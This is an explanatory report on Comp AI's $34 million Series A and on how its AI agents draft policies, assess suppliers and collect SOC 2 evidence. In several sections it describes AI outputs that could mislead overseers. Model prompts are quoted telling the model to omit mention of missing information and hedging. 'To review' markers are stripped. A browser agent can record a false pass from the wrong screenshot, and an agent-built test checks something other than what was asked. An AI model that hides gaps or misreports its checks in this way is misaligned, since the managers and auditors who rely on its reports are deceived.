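# Comp AI's $34 million funding round and AI agents for security compliance

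## What a security audit checks and who needs one

On 17 September 2026, the Miami company Comp AI announced that it had raised $34 million to build AI agents for security compliance (Dina, 2026, *Comp AI raises $34m for agentic security compliance*). These agents are language models that use tools such as a browser to carry out a task in several steps. They prepare other companies for security audits, and Comp AI now wants them to keep checking those companies' security after the audit.

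Such audits exist because businesses hand much of their data to suppliers. A company that uses online payroll or booking software keeps its records on machines that somebody else runs, and if the supplier loses them, the company still has to answer to its own clients. It can't easily inspect the supplier itself, and a supplier with 500 customers could hardly host 500 inspections. So buyers ask for an outside auditor's report before they sign. Some use it to decide whether to do business with a supplier at all, according to KPMG's *Beyond compliance* (2025). Suppliers get audited mostly to win sales. Latacora's *The SOC2 starting seven* (2020), a guide by security consultants, tells start-ups to expect big customers to demand a report before closing a deal, and says there is little other reason to get one.

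Suppose a hospital wants to buy appointment software from a 20-person company. The software will hold patients' names and the reasons for their visits, so the hospital sends a security questionnaire and requests a SOC 2 Type II report, which the company doesn't have. Companies typically used to start pursuing SOC 2 at about 100 employees but now start with as few as 10 or 20, according to Secureframe, a seller of compliance software cited in Sacra's *SOC 2 as Startup Standard*.

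### An opinion, a certificate and two laws

In a SOC 2 (System and Organization Controls) report, a licensed, independent accounting firm, called the service auditor, gives its opinion on a service company's controls over customer data. A control is a specific safeguard the company says it operates, such as encrypting every laptop's disk. The auditor examines the controls against criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants (AICPA) and signs the report.

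Nobody issues a SOC 2 certificate, although people often say "SOC 2 certified". *What Is SOC 2 Compliance?* (Pierce, 2026), an auditor's guide for clients, describes a supposed SOC 2 report that a vendor had put together alone, without an auditor. It contained a system description, a list of controls and management's own statement that the controls met the criteria.

ISO/IEC 27001 is an international standard for an information security management system, meaning the way an organisation assesses its security risks, treats them and keeps improving. IEC (2022), the standard's co-publisher, describes the requirements as generic, for organisations of any type or size, and says an organisation cannot claim conformity if it leaves out any of the main clauses. An accredited certification body issues a certificate to an organisation that meets the standard. A SOC 2 report is more detailed than the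 certificate because it lists the auditor's individual tests and their results, but the two audits overlap enough that companies often reuse evidence from one for the other.

HIPAA, the US health privacy law, binds both the hospital and the software company whether or not anybody audits them. The US health department issued guidance on cloud suppliers in October 2016. Hogan Lovells' *New HHS Guidance Makes Clear HIPAA Applies in the Cloud* explains that, under this guidance, a supplier that stores patient data is a "business associate" even if it cannot read the data. The hospital and the supplier must therefore sign a business associate agreement, a contract that sets out the permitted uses of the data and obliges the supplier to safeguard it.

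The same guidance did not require the hospital to audit its supplier. According to Password Protected's *Cloud Hosts Are Business Associates Under HIPAA Security Rule* (2016), the hospital needs "satisfactory assurances" in the written agreement. According to a summary by the cloud company ClearDATA, the supplier did not have to let customers audit its security practices, although a customer could insist on further assurances by contract. The hospital's request for a SOC 2 report is an example. No law requires the report, and on its own it does not show that the supplier complies with HIPAA. An auditor can extend the examination to cover HIPAA's security rule, and some healthcare customers prefer this.

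The second law, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), would apply if the company also handled the personal data of people in Europe. Customers there need a data processing agreement from it. Some suppliers have all these documents ready. For example, the cloud host Fly.io, on its page *Compliance Made Easy*, offers a SOC 2 Type II report, pre-signed agreements for HIPAA and GDPR, and answers to security questionnaires.

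### From scope to opinion

A SOC 2 examination starts with scope. The company and the auditor agree on the services, systems and locations that the report will cover. For the hospital's supplier, the appointment product and the cloud account on which it runs would be in. They also choose from five trust services categories, which AICPA's *2017 Trust Services Criteria for Security, Availability, Processing Integrity, Confidentiality, and Privacy* (2020) define roughly as follows:

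- **Security:** protection of information and systems against unauthorised access, disclosure and damage.
- **Availability:** whether customers can get at the system and its information when they need to.
- **Processing integrity:** whether processing is complete, valid, accurate, timely and authorised.
- **Confidentiality:** protection of information that the company has designated as confidential, trade secrets included.
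- **Privacy:** proper collection, use, retention, disclosure and disposal of personal information.

Every SOC 2 report covers security. The other categories are optional, and Pierce advises against taking all five in order to look thorough, since an irrelevant category adds cost without adding assurance. The hospital would probably want availability as well, because a clinic can't run without its appointment list. (The AICPA revised the explanatory notes to the criteria in 2022 but left the criteria alone, as Colby (2023), in *Trust Services Criteria (TSCs) for SOC 2 Reports*, points out.)

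A company's controls have to meet the security criteria, which fall into nine groups, from leadership and risk assessment to access, software changes and suppliers. The criteria set aims, and each company chooses how to reach them. For example, criterion CC6.2 requires a company to authorise new users before giving them access and to remove access when they should no longer have it. A manager might approve each request in a ticket, or the personnel system might assign access automatically by role. Either method can meet the criterion, so sound reports on two companies can look very different.

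For each control the company must then produce evidence, a record showing that the control exists or worked. Examples from Pierce and from Phase's *Speedrunning SOC 2 Type 2* (2025), a software start-up's guide for very small companies, give an idea of what the hospital's supplier would have to gather:

| Subject | A control the company might adopt | Evidence for the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Leavers lose their accounts within one business day | List of leavers, with the date on which each account closed |
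| Software changes | A second engineer approves every change before release | Approval records from the code repository |
| Laptops | Management software enforces disk encryption | Export of the settings on each device |
| Backups | The database backs itself up, and staff test a restore | Backup settings and a dated record of the test |
| Suppliers | Staff review the security of each important supplier | Register of suppliers, with links to their own reports |

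The company also writes a description of its system, and management signs an assertion that the description is fair and that the controls meet the criteria.

Next, to test anything that happens repeatedly, the auditor asks for the full list of cases in the period, called the population, and picks a sample. In Pierce's mock example, the auditor selects 25 employees who left and compares each one's departure date with the date their account closed. Two kept access to live systems for 9 and 16 days after leaving, against a promised limit of one business day. The auditor records each late case in the report as an exception.

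If one account removal in twenty were late, a random sample of 25 from a large population would miss every late case about 28% of the time. This is rarely a problem at a 20-person company, where perhaps two people leave in a year and the auditor can check both. If nobody leaves, the company only has to show that the control was in place and ready, according to Phase's guide.

The auditor's methods also differ in strength. Asking an employee whether the company reviews access rights provides weak evidence. KPMG rates inspecting the records, or repeating the check on a sample, as generally more persuasive. Latacora criticizes SOC 2 as a matter of "documentation, not reality". That seems too harsh for a test like the one on leavers, which compares a company's promise with what its systems recorded, but fairer for a report that rests mostly on interviews.

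At the end, the auditor gives one of four opinions. An unmodified or "clean" opinion means the company met the criteria, and a qualified opinion means it met them except in a specific area. An adverse opinion means it did not meet them, and a disclaimer means the auditor couldn't get enough evidence to judge. Most reports carry a clean opinion, but many of those still list a few exceptions, so the hospital should read the test results as well as the first page. The accounting firm Plante Moran considers a report with no blemishes no better than a transparent one.

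SOC 2 concerns the security of the company, not of its products, as the security engineer Thomas Ptacek put it in a remark that Willison (2022) reposted. A hospital might assume that a clean report covers both. An audit can reveal whether support staff could get into the live servers, but not whether an outsider could extract patient records by typing database commands into the appointment form. Finding that sort of flaw requires a penetration test, an authorised attempt to break in.

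### Type I and Type II

A Type I report covers the design of the controls on one date. A Type II report also covers how they worked over a period, typically 3 to 12 months, and describes the auditor's tests and their results. Most large customers want a Type II.

An auditor can't finish a Type II report before the observation period ends, however fast everyone works, because the opinion covers the whole period and some of the evidence doesn't exist until the last day. For example, an employee may leave in the final week, and the auditor must be able to select that person for the sample. The last quarter's access review also has to happen before anyone can inspect its record. Pierce estimates that the remaining testing and writing take 4 to 8 weeks after the period ends.

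If the hospital's supplier has its controls running on 1 March and chooses a six-month audit period, the period ends on 31 August and the report arrives between late September and late October. With a three-month period, the report would arrive in the summer. AICPA guidance allows that, but Pierce doubts that a report covering so short a period is worth much more than a Type I, and his firm recommends at least six months. The supplier can ask whether the hospital will accept a Type I report until the Type II is ready. Many customers do when a Type II is on its way.

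This limits what any software can promise. When Comp AI (2026) announced its funding, it spoke of making software companies "compliant in days rather than quarters". That could be true of the preparation, but it can't be true of a Type II report. Journal of Accountancy's *Promises of ‘fast and easy’ threaten SOC credibility* also notes that auditors don't use the word "compliance" for the result of a SOC 2 examination.

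### From spreadsheets to compliance platforms

Companies used to prepare for audits by hand, often with a consultant who told them what auditors wanted. The auditor sent a long list of information requests, and staff answered it with screenshots and exported files. They kept separate spreadsheets for the supplier register, the risk assessment and the record of departed employees.

Vanta, Drata and their competitors turned much of this into software. These first-generation compliance platforms start from a ready-made list of controls, so a start-up doesn't have to write its own. The company connects the platform to the systems it already uses, such as Google Workspace for staff accounts and Amazon's cloud for servers. The platform then reads their settings through an API, an interface that lets one program query another, and compares them with the controls. A dashboard shows what passes and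 what fails, such as a laptop without encryption or an employee without a second login factor, and someone is assigned to fix each failure. Sacra's *Prescriptive SOC 2 Defaults for Startups* describes Vanta's product in similar terms. CipherStash, a security company that used Vanta, explains in *Compliance doesn’t have to be scary* that it waited until Vanta showed 85% of the framework complete, then began the audit and gave the auditor direct access to the platform.

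It is hard to say how much the platforms lowered the price. Sacra's *Auditors Embrace High-Volume SOC 2* puts an audit before automation at $50,000 to $100,000, but Latacora was telling start-ups in 2020 to budget $15,000. Pierce puts current audit fees at $15,000 to more than $100,000, depending on scope and size. Very small companies report less. WarpBuild, a five-person company that runs build servers for programmers, gives $8,000 to $10,000 for the first year, half for its platform (Sprinto) and half for its auditor. Phase's guide suggests $10,000 to $15,000 a year. WarpBuild's auditor therefore received at most $5,000, a price at which Pierce tells buyers to ask who is doing the testing. That question is reasonable, though Pierce's firm sells audits and has an interest in the warning.

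WarpBuild took about six months to get its Type II report, and half of that was the observation period. The company signed up with Sprinto on 29 March, finished putting its controls in place on 13 May, collected evidence until 13 August and received the signed report on 24 September. Pierce tells a company starting from nothing to expect 6 to 12 months.

People still did much of the work. According to WarpBuild, most sellers advertised 80% to 95% automation, but setting up the controls still took about seven days of engineering time. Pierce estimates that a first examination takes 40 to 80 hours of staff time, and more if there are serious gaps to close. The connections also produced errors. Sprinto flagged routine changes by an automatic program as unreviewed, and its support staff corrected the records in bulk once a week.

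Phase, which used a platform called Oneleet, says to expect requests for more evidence on about 26% of controls during the observation period. This evidence includes fresh inventories, screenshots with the date visible, and records of how staff handled particular events. Employees also had to write and sign policies that matched what the company did. At the hospital's supplier, someone would still have to decide each quarter who should keep access to the patient records.

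## The $34 million round and the company behind it

Two venture capital firms, Roo Capital and Grand Ventures, led the $34 million round. It was a Series A, typically a start-up's first large sale of shares, after one or two smaller rounds that pay for a first product. Comp AI named no other investors. It also did not disclose a valuation, the value the deal implies for the whole company, so outsiders can't tell how large a stake the investors bought. A one-fifth stake would imply that the company was worth $170 million after the deal, and a one-tenth stake would imply $340 million.

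Comp AI plans to spend the money on product development and on hiring engineers, salespeople and customer support staff for its Miami and New York offices. It wants to attract larger customers, which have more complicated security requirements, and to sell security testing alongside audit preparation. It did not say how it would divide the money.

*Comp AI raises $34m to turn compliance into continuous monitoring* (Dina, 2026) reports that TechCrunch put the company's total funding at $37.5 million. Comp AI has announced two rounds, $2.6 million in August 2025 and $34 million in September 2026, which total $36.6 million. Neither Dina nor Comp AI explains the other $900,000. It may have come from individuals or accelerators, since start-ups often take small sums from them without announcing it.

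### From a free alternative to a Series A

Comp AI gives January 2025 as its founding date, but in March 2025 Bubba AI (2025), the legal entity behind the product, said that Lewis Carhart had founded it in late 2024. January may be when the product came out.

On 29 January 2025, Comp AI (2025) announced from San Francisco that it was launching an open-source compliance platform as a free alternative to Vanta and Drata. The first version scanned Amazon and Google cloud accounts, tracked staff training and laptops, and kept registers of risks and suppliers. It also had a policy editor, the only listed feature that mentioned AI. On paper, the product looked much like the first-generation platforms.

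The company promoted that price by telling start-ups that traditional platforms could cost hundreds of thousands of dollars a year. Some large enterprises may pay that much, but start-ups don't. WarpBuild paid its platform at most $5,000 in the first year, and Sacra puts Drata's average contract at $13,500 a year.

Carhart's stated goal was to help 100,000 companies achieve compliance by 2032, about six times as many customers as Vanta has now. Comp AI had 1,000 customers in September 2026 and would have to double that number roughly every year through 2032 to reach the goal.

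The product launched a second time on 4 April 2025, on Product Hunt, where people vote for new products. It received 630 votes and came first that day, according to hunted.space. The company later said it had emerged "from stealth" in April, although it had been issuing press releases since January.

On 1 August 2025, Comp AI (2025) made its first funding announcement, a $2.6 million pre-seed round led jointly by Grand Ventures and OSS Capital, a firm that backs open-source companies. David Cramer, who founded the software company Sentry, and Ben Tossell of Ben's Bites also invested. By then the company had shifted its pitch from a free tool to automation. It claimed that its AI could handle up to 90% of the compliance process and that its first customers had together saved more than 2,500 hours of manual work.

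That second claim gives a rough idea of the company's size at the time. Pierce estimates that a first examination takes 40 to 80 staff hours, so 2,500 hours would be the entire effort of about 30 to 60 companies. Comp AI did not explain how it counted the hours, and if it counted more per customer, the total would represent fewer customers.

Carhart has been chief executive throughout. The other two founders are Claudio Fuentes and Mariano Fuentes. Nathan Owen, a general partner at Grand Ventures, writes in *Why We Invested in Comp AI* that all three met while building AI workflow automation at a company called Leap AI. The founders say they went through SOC 2 at earlier companies and found it slow. In the summer of 2025, a photo caption in Comp AI (2025) listed Claudio Fuentes as chief technology officer and Mariano Fuentes as chief product officer. By the Series A, Claudio Fuentes had become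 chief operating officer and Mariano Fuentes ran technology.

Comp AI was still small when it moved its headquarters to Aventura, near Miami, into what it called its first dedicated office. Seven employees would work there at first, and the company hoped to hire about 20 more within 100 days. It also kept smaller offices in New York and in Southampton, England. In June 2026 it hired Auburn Stevens from the finance company Ramp as head of partnerships (Comp AI, 2026). Stevens has experience building sales partnerships, including with accounting and consulting firms.

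### Customers and revenue

With the Series A, Comp AI reported more than 1,000 customers and a 15-fold rise in annual recurring revenue (ARR) over the previous year. ARR is the yearly value of the subscriptions a company holds at a given moment. Comp AI did not give its ARR for either year, so the growth figure is hard to interpret. A 15-fold rise could mean growth from $100,000 to $1.5 million, or from $1 million to $15 million.

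The customer count narrows this down a little, because each starting point implies an average price:

| ARR a year earlier | ARR after 15-fold growth | Average per customer, with 1,000 customers |
|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $1.5 million | $1,500 |
| $300,000 | $4.5 million | $4,500 |
| $1 million | $15 million | $15,000 |

WarpBuild's platform cost $4,000 to $5,000, which is close to the middle row, and Drata's average of $13,500 is closer to the bottom row. If Comp AI charges between those two amounts, its ARR is roughly $4 million to $14 million. That estimate could easily be wrong because it relies on rivals' prices and assumes that all 1,000 customers pay.

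Comp AI was also only about eight months old at the start of the comparison, in September 2025, and had announced its pre-seed money just weeks before. A business at that stage can multiply its revenue by signing a few hundred small customers. Vanta only tripled its ARR in the two years to April 2026, but it reached $300 million (Lazarus, 2026, *Vanta hits $300 million ARR as ‘shadow AI’ explodes across corporate America*), which means it added about $200 million. Comp AI would have added $14 million in the most favourable row of the table.

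Comp AI's growth appears to have slowed, judging by its own earlier figures. In August 2025 it claimed "monthly growth exceeding 89%", without saying what had grown. At that rate, a business would grow about 2,000-fold in a year. A 15-fold rise over a year works out at about 25% a month. That is still fast, and no company keeps up 89% for long, but the gap shows that a growth rate from the first few months is a poor forecast.

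Comp AI also said in its Series A announcement that it had "grown 10x year-over-year", but did not say what had grown. If it meant customers, the company went from about 100 to 1,000 while ARR grew 15-fold, so the average customer now pays about one and a half times as much. That would fit with a move towards larger customers. Because the claim appears in a sentence about hiring plans, it could just as well refer to staff.

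In August 2025, Comp AI said its pre-launch testing programme had attracted more than 3,500 companies. A year later it reported just over 1,000 customers, so most of those companies apparently did not sign up or did not stay.

Comp AI has not disclosed its customer retention rate, which is probably the most important figure missing. A start-up may buy audit preparation to close one big sale and then cancel. If the company had about 100 customers in September 2025, around 900 of its present 1,000 joined within the past year, and those on annual contracts have not yet had to decide whether to renew. The company's ARR includes revenue from all of them as if they will renew.

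More is known about Vanta, which is also private. It has more than 16,000 customers, and people with knowledge of its finances told Lazarus that its net revenue retention was above 100%. This means that its existing customers, as a group, were paying more than they had a year earlier, even after cancellations. Comp AI has not published its net revenue retention.

Comp AI also has not published its revenue, profit or loss, or total headcount. Headcount would help test the claim that agents do work that people do elsewhere. Vanta has roughly 1,000 employees, or one for every 16 customers. If Comp AI serves its 1,000 customers with far fewer than 60 people, that would be some evidence that its software does more of the work, though it could also mean that its customers are smaller or get less help.

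Lagonsin (2026) noted in *Comp AI raises USD $34 million in Series A funding*, published on 29 September, that the company provided no breakdown of customer deployments or contract sizes. Comp AI does not seem to have released new figures between then and early December.

### The investors' case

Varun Sridhar, a principal at Roo Capital, said that businesses can no longer treat compliance as "an annual box-checking exercise" because AI is changing security too quickly. Sridhar believes that Carhart and Claudio Fuentes saw this early, and that the speed at which customers arrived shows they want a continuous service. Roo Capital invests in young companies and also offers them an in-house recruiting firm and help with sales (Roo Capital, 2026). Sridhar joined the firm in February 2026, seven months before the round. The firm had recently started a new fund to lead rounds from pre-seed to Series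 A.

The customer numbers support the idea that small companies want an easier audit, but they are weaker evidence that those companies want year-round security checks. A company that signs up because a hospital has asked for a SOC 2 report may have no interest in the checks, and Comp AI has not said how many of its customers use them.

Grand Ventures has known the company for longer and gives more specific reasons for investing. Owen, explaining the pre-seed investment, wrote that nearly all of Grand's portfolio companies had been through a compliance process and disliked it. Owen wrote that Vanta and Drata had brought order to the work but assumed that a customer had time, a budget and somebody who understood auditors, while Comp AI was for teams with none of these. While examining the company, Grand spoke to solo founders and two-person teams who had achieved SOC 2 with Comp AI without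 hiring a compliance specialist. Owen had not seen that before in a portfolio of more than 30 companies.

It may have been new to Grand, but very small companies such as the five-person WarpBuild do manage SOC 2 on other platforms.

By the Series A, Owen said, more and more of Grand's portfolio companies were switching to Comp AI because they were frustrated with rival platforms, and all of them "raved" about it. Owen also recalled visiting the company in New York when it was four people in a single room.

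Grand already owned part of Comp AI when Owen said this, and its stake gains value as Comp AI attracts customers and investors. Grand is also a shareholder in the companies that switched, so they may have heard of Comp AI from Grand and would have some reason to be polite about it. Owen did not say how many companies switched. If 30 did, they would be about 3% of Comp AI's customers, too few to explain the customer count or to show much about the other 97%.

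Daniel Rascon, chief technology officer of Persona AI, gives a more detailed account of switching on Comp AI's website. He says Persona AI was 30% to 40% of the way through the process with Vanta when it changed platforms, and that in less than two weeks it was ready to start the observation period for a Type II report. Comp AI chose this testimonial, and Persona AI had already done some of the work under Vanta. Still, it is a believable example of preparation in days, with the months of observation yet to come.

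The investment itself is probably stronger evidence than the quotations. Series A investors normally see a company's revenue and contracts before they invest, and Roo had no announced stake to protect. Grand, which describes itself as a pre-seed and seed investor, led a second round at a later stage than usual for the firm. Both firms presumably know the ARR figure, which outsiders don't have, and were satisfied with it.

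But investors check whether a business is growing and may not check the quality of the audits behind that growth. Delve, the rival later accused of faking compliance, had raised $32 million from professional investors, and Sacra's *$300M/year SOC 2 for AI* gives Delve's valuation as $300 million.

### How the round compares

Comp AI's round is large for a new compliance company and small beside the money that Vanta and Drata have raised.

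| Company | Latest known round | Led by |
|---|---|---|
| Drata | $200 million Series C, December 2022 | ICONIQ Growth (co-lead) |
| Vanta | $150 million Series D, July 2025 | Wellington Management |
| Comp AI | $34 million Series A, September 2026 | Roo Capital and Grand Ventures |
| Zania | $18 million Series A | NEA |
| HelmGuard | $7.3 million seed, September 2026 | Infinity Ventures and Frontline |

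Bloomberg's *Vanta Notches $4.15 Billion Valuation With New Funding Round* (2025) reported that Vanta's round valued it at $4.15 billion, up from $2.45 billion a year earlier. Vanta has raised $504 million since 2021, about 13 times Comp AI's total. Sacra estimates that Vanta had about $220 million in annual recurring revenue at the time, so the round valued it at almost 19 times that revenue.

Drata's investors valued it at $2 billion in December 2022, 66 times its ARR of $30 million. By early 2025 its ARR had more than tripled. Sacra puts it at $98 million that January, and in February *Drata's Milestone*, by its investors Yunger and Solomon (2025), announced that it had passed $100 million. At Vanta's multiple, $98 million of ARR would make Drata worth about $1.8 billion, so two years of rapid growth had not quite caught up with its 2022 valuation. Comp AI's investors may also have paid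 for several years of growth in advance, but outsiders can't work that out without a valuation or a revenue figure.

Comp AI's rival Oneleet raised the round closest in size, $33 million, according to SecurityWeek. Oneleet already sells compliance software combined with penetration testing, code scanning and monitoring of cloud accounts, a combination Comp AI wants to build with its new money. Sacra estimates that Oneleet's annual recurring revenue was $9 million in September 2025.

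Other start-ups describe their agents in much the same way. Zania, founded in 2023, sells AI "teammates" that collect evidence, test controls and assess suppliers, according to SecurityWeek's *Zania Raises $18 Million for AI-Powered GRC Platform* (GRC stands for governance, risk and compliance). Its Series A brought its total funding to $20 million. Investors are also backing AI for audits and financial controls. Axios (2026) reported a $37 million Series A in June for Andera, which automates corporate audit and compliance testing. In December Petual raised $25 million for software that helps public companies comply with Sarbanes-Oxley, the US law on financial controls. More than 50 public companies use it, according to Grigera Naón's *Startup Petual raises $25 million for its AI tools* (2026).

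HelmGuard, a London company, announced its seed round eight days before Comp AI's Series A. Its agents take information about risks directly from a company's documents and systems instead of relying on questionnaires. In *HelmGuard raises $7.3m to replace compliance paperwork with AI agents*, Dina (2026) reported chief executive John Daley's complaint that most compliance platforms exist to document a process and now use AI to produce the documents faster, which helps nobody decide anything. Daley sells a competing product, but his complaint is a fair one to put to any company whose agents write policies and gather evidence, as Comp AI's do.

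## How the agents write policies and collect evidence

Daley's complaint that compliance platforms use AI mainly to produce documents faster applies more to Comp AI's drafting than to its evidence collection. Language models draft policies, supplier assessments and answers to customers' questionnaires. Much of the evidence comes from ordinary code that reads settings in other systems, as on older platforms. A browser agent collects evidence from systems the code can't reach.

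Comp AI publishes most of its code, along with detailed user instructions, so outsiders can check much of this. The fullest public description of how the product uses its models is CodeDocs Vault's *AI & LLM Integration*, an apparently machine-written summary of the public code. It warrants some caution, since another summary on the same site names a different database for the product's search index, though the two may describe different versions.

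### Policies from onboarding answers

A new customer first answers questions about its business. The hospital's supplier would enter its industry, headcount, laptop types, software, hosting provider and the kinds of data it handles, then choose SOC 2 and HIPAA as its frameworks. According to CodeDocs Vault's *AI & LLM Architecture*, each policy starts as a template with blanks for these answers and passages marked for particular frameworks. A language model fills in the blanks, removes the passages that don't apply and produces the finished text.

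Comp AI's code contains policy templates, and customers get text adapted to their answers. The company's advertised claim that policies are "written for your business, not a template" is therefore wrong if taken literally. Using templates isn't a drawback here, because a model writing freely would have more room to invent commitments.

Users make later changes in a policy editor. They describe a change in plain words, and the model proposes a complete new version with additions and deletions marked, which makes unwanted edits easy to spot. The policy doesn't change until the user confirms, as Help Net Security's *Comp AI* explains. A first draft is harder to check because there is no earlier version to compare it with, and a founder who has never written a security policy has to judge whether pages of plausible text are true.

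A draft might commit the supplier to removing access within one business day of someone leaving, when its only administrator usually takes a week, and nothing in the text would look wrong. The auditor may later report an exception, or may never notice if nobody leaves during the audit period. CodeDocs Vault also describes a step that removes "to review" markers from the model's drafts. If that is right, customers lose the markers that show which passages most need reading.

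A model also drafts the company background, a list of critical suppliers and the system description for the auditor. Management must assert that the system description is fair. CodeDocs Vault quotes instructions for the model never to mention missing information and to avoid hedging words such as "may" and "likely". This prevents a description full of "no information available", which would be useless, but it can also hide a gap or a guess from the manager who signs. That manager therefore has to check the draft against what the company really does.

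### Supplier assessments

To assess a supplier, the software collects text from the main pages of the supplier's website and searches for news of security incidents. A model then rates the risk as low, medium or high, lists the certifications it found and proposes follow-up tasks. During onboarding, a model also drafts ways to reduce each supplier's risk. According to CodeDocs Vault, the software saves the assessment as soon as the model finishes, and people get involved only afterwards, to work through the tasks.

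The weakness is that the supplier wrote most of the source material. If the supplier claims on its website to have a SOC 2 report, the model can record one without anybody having read it. The vendor in Pierce's example, which wrote its own "SOC 2 report" without an auditor, might well get a good rating. A clean news search also means little for a small supplier, because journalists rarely cover breaches at little-known companies. An employee still has to request the report and read the auditor's opinion and the exceptions.

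### Branch protection, from requirement to stored evidence

SOC 2's security criteria cover changes to software. To meet them, the hospital's supplier has chosen a common control that requires a second engineer to approve every change before release. The supplier keeps its code on GitHub in repositories, one for each program or component. Each repository has branches, which are parallel versions of the code, and the branch called "main" usually holds the version customers run. Branch protection is a set of rules on a branch, one of which blocks any change that another engineer hasn't approved.

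In Comp AI, the control becomes evidence as follows:

1. The requirement appears as a task called "Code Changes".
2. An administrator connects GitHub and selects the repositories to monitor. Unless the administrator names other branches, the check looks only at main.
3. Once a day, the software asks GitHub for the rules on each selected branch. GitHub's interface returns them for one named branch of one repository at a time.
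4. The check records a pass or a failure, with the name of the resource, a description and the settings it read. A failure also gets a severity and a suggested fix. The format comes from *Integrations*, a guide for developers in Comp AI's code repository.
5. When the check passes, the software marks the task as done, according to the user documentation, Comp AI's *Integrations*.

These steps don't use a language model, and nobody approves the result. The most important decision is the administrator's choice of repositories in the second step.

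Suppose the supplier has twelve repositories and the administrator selects one, meaning to add the others later. That repository has branch protection on main, so the check passes and "Code Changes" is marked done. Engineers can still change the other eleven, including the one that handles patient records, without approval. The stored evidence is accurate for that one repository, but anyone who sees only the finished task will assume it covers all twelve.

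An auditor can catch this by getting the full list of repositories from GitHub and sampling from it. If the other eleven have no protection, one repository picked at random exposes the gap 11 times out of 12. Sampling from the list in Comp AI would never expose it, because that list contains only the one protected repository. The company may have a good reason to leave a repository out, since the marketing website may be outside the scope of the audit, but it should write down the reason for each one.

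Repositories can also be left out by accident. According to Comp AI's instructions, the selection list omits personal repositories and, until the user authorises them, organisations that enforce single sign-on. A company that releases software from a branch other than main has to add that branch by hand. The instructions describe the check as confirming that protection rules exist, but don't specify which rules. A branch might require automated tests to pass and still let an engineer release a change alone, which would not meet the supplier's control.

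The branch protection check fails if nobody has selected a repository, but the *Integrations* guide gives looser advice for other checks. It tells developers to log an empty response instead of failing it, because having no items isn't always an error. That makes sense for a list of open security alerts, but an empty list can also mean that the connection lacks permission to see anything.

### Laptops

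Comp AI's device agent is a small desktop program, and nothing in its documentation suggests that it uses a language model. Each employee installs it and signs in. Comp AI documents four hourly checks:

- whether disk encryption is on
- whether antivirus protection is active
- whether the system enforces passwords of at least eight characters
- whether the screen locks within 15 minutes

The program can repair some failures itself, sometimes after asking for the system password. The company's website also lists a fifth check, on the firewall, that isn't in the documentation. The website says failures are "flagged instantly", but the checks run only once an hour.

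On a Mac, the antivirus check accepts XProtect, which Apple builds into the operating system, so a pass shows very little. Laptops that don't report to the program are a larger gap. A laptop stops reporting if the employee quits the program or signs out, and a contractor's own laptop may never have reported at all, so the supplier has to compare the list of devices with its list of staff. Employees who can't install the program send screenshots of their settings, which only show how the laptop was set up on the day they took them.

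### Tests in plain language

Users can describe a test in a sentence for anything the ready-made checks don't cover. Comp AI's *Automated Evidence* gives the example of checking whether Dependabot, GitHub's tool for finding vulnerable components, is turned on. The agent builds the test and asks for any access keys it needs. The user runs the test once, looks at the result and publishes the test, which then runs on a schedule.

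The user approves a single result and may not understand the logic behind it. In the documented example, the user asks the agent to check that Dependabot is on, but the agent builds a test that looks for Dependabot's alerts instead. A repository might show no alerts because its components are safe or because somebody turned Dependabot off, and a carelessly built test would pass in both cases. The example also refers to "my GitHub repository" in the singular, so the problem of the twelve repositories could recur. It would be sensible to turn Dependabot off in a trial repository before publishing the test and confirm that the test fails.

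### Screenshots from a browser agent

Some services have no interface for other programs. Comp AI's *Browser Automations* describes an agent that opens the service in a real browser, signs in, finds the right page and takes a screenshot. The user supplies the web address and login, describes what to capture and can add a condition for passing, for example that everyone must use two-factor authentication. The software stamps the screenshot with the requirement, the address and the time. If the user sets no condition, the software stores the screenshot without marking it as a pass or fail.

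The user watches a trial run before saving the automation. Later runs are unattended, but they pause if the agent reaches something only a person can clear, such as a captcha. According to CodeDocs Vault, the agent uses Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and can take up to 20 steps.

A likely error is that the agent takes a screenshot of a page that is related to the control but doesn't prove it. For example, many services have one page where users can turn on two-factor authentication for their own accounts and another where an administrator can require it for everyone. A screenshot of the first page would be genuine and correctly dated, but it wouldn't show that everyone must use two-factor authentication. If the model accepts it anyway, the company gets a false pass, which may repeat on every run until a person looks at the screenshot.

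### The trust page

The trust page shows customers the supplier's policies and controls. According to Comp AI's *Trust Access*, an employee of the hospital requests access, an administrator at the supplier approves the request and the employee signs a confidentiality agreement. The employee then gets a link to the documents, which works for 30 days unless the administrator chooses another period. The administrator can exempt people with trusted email domains from signing.

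The hospital can also upload its security questionnaire and get it back completed, typically within 5 to 30 seconds. A model writes the answers from the supplier's published policies. The supplier's administrator has already approved the hospital's access but doesn't review the answers before the hospital receives them. According to CodeDocs Vault, the model may use only the text it receives and must otherwise reply that it found no evidence. This should limit made-up answers, but the policies don't show whether the supplier follows them. If a policy says the supplier removes departing employees' access within one business day, the model will answer yes to a question about it, even if the last two people to leave kept their access for weeks.

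Comp AI says its trust pages show only verified controls and automatically remove any control that fails. Its own trust page lists policies, controls and the company's status under frameworks such as SOC 2 and ISO 27001. Automatic removal keeps failed controls off the page, but it also hides the failure, because a visitor can't tell whether a missing control was removed yesterday or the company never had it. The hospital would learn more if the page marked the control as failing. A control that passed wrongly, such as the one checked on only one repository out of twelve, would stay on the page.

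### Open source and 580 integrations

According to the notice in Comp AI's code repository, the product is "open core": about 99% of the code is under the AGPLv3 licence, and the rest is under a commercial licence. This contradicts the company's comparison with its rival Sprinto, where it describes its platform as "100% open source". Help Net Security describes the commercially licensed part as features for large enterprises. The AGPLv3 lets anyone run and modify the code, but anyone who offers a modified version as an online service must share the changes. Outsiders can read the commercial code, which is in the same public repository, but can't use it freely.

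A specialist can read exactly how the branch protection check decides on a pass, but can't tell from the code whether Comp AI's hosted service runs the same version, or how often a model drafts a false statement or misreads a screenshot. These limits matter more than the missing 1%. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, recorded 1,505 GitHub stars for the repository in April 2026. The stars measure interest, and most of the people who gave them have probably not inspected the code.

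The reported number of integrations varies. The same comparison with Sprinto gives both 11 "native integrations" and "580+" integrations. The user documentation lists eight. CodeDocs Vault's *Comp AI Architecture Documentation* lists ten, while CodeDocs Vault's *Comp AI* gives a total of more than 30.

Comp AI doesn't explain how it counts. It mentions a "custom agent for any API" next to the figure of 11, so the 580 probably includes services that a customer can reach only by having the agent build a connection. But the company says on its home page that the product works with all 580 "out of the box". Some of the difference may also come from pages written at different times.

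Even a built-in integration may do very little. The one for Rippling, a personnel system, only imports the list of employees. A buyer would learn more from the names of the checks for the ten or so systems it uses than from any total count.

### How much of the work is automated

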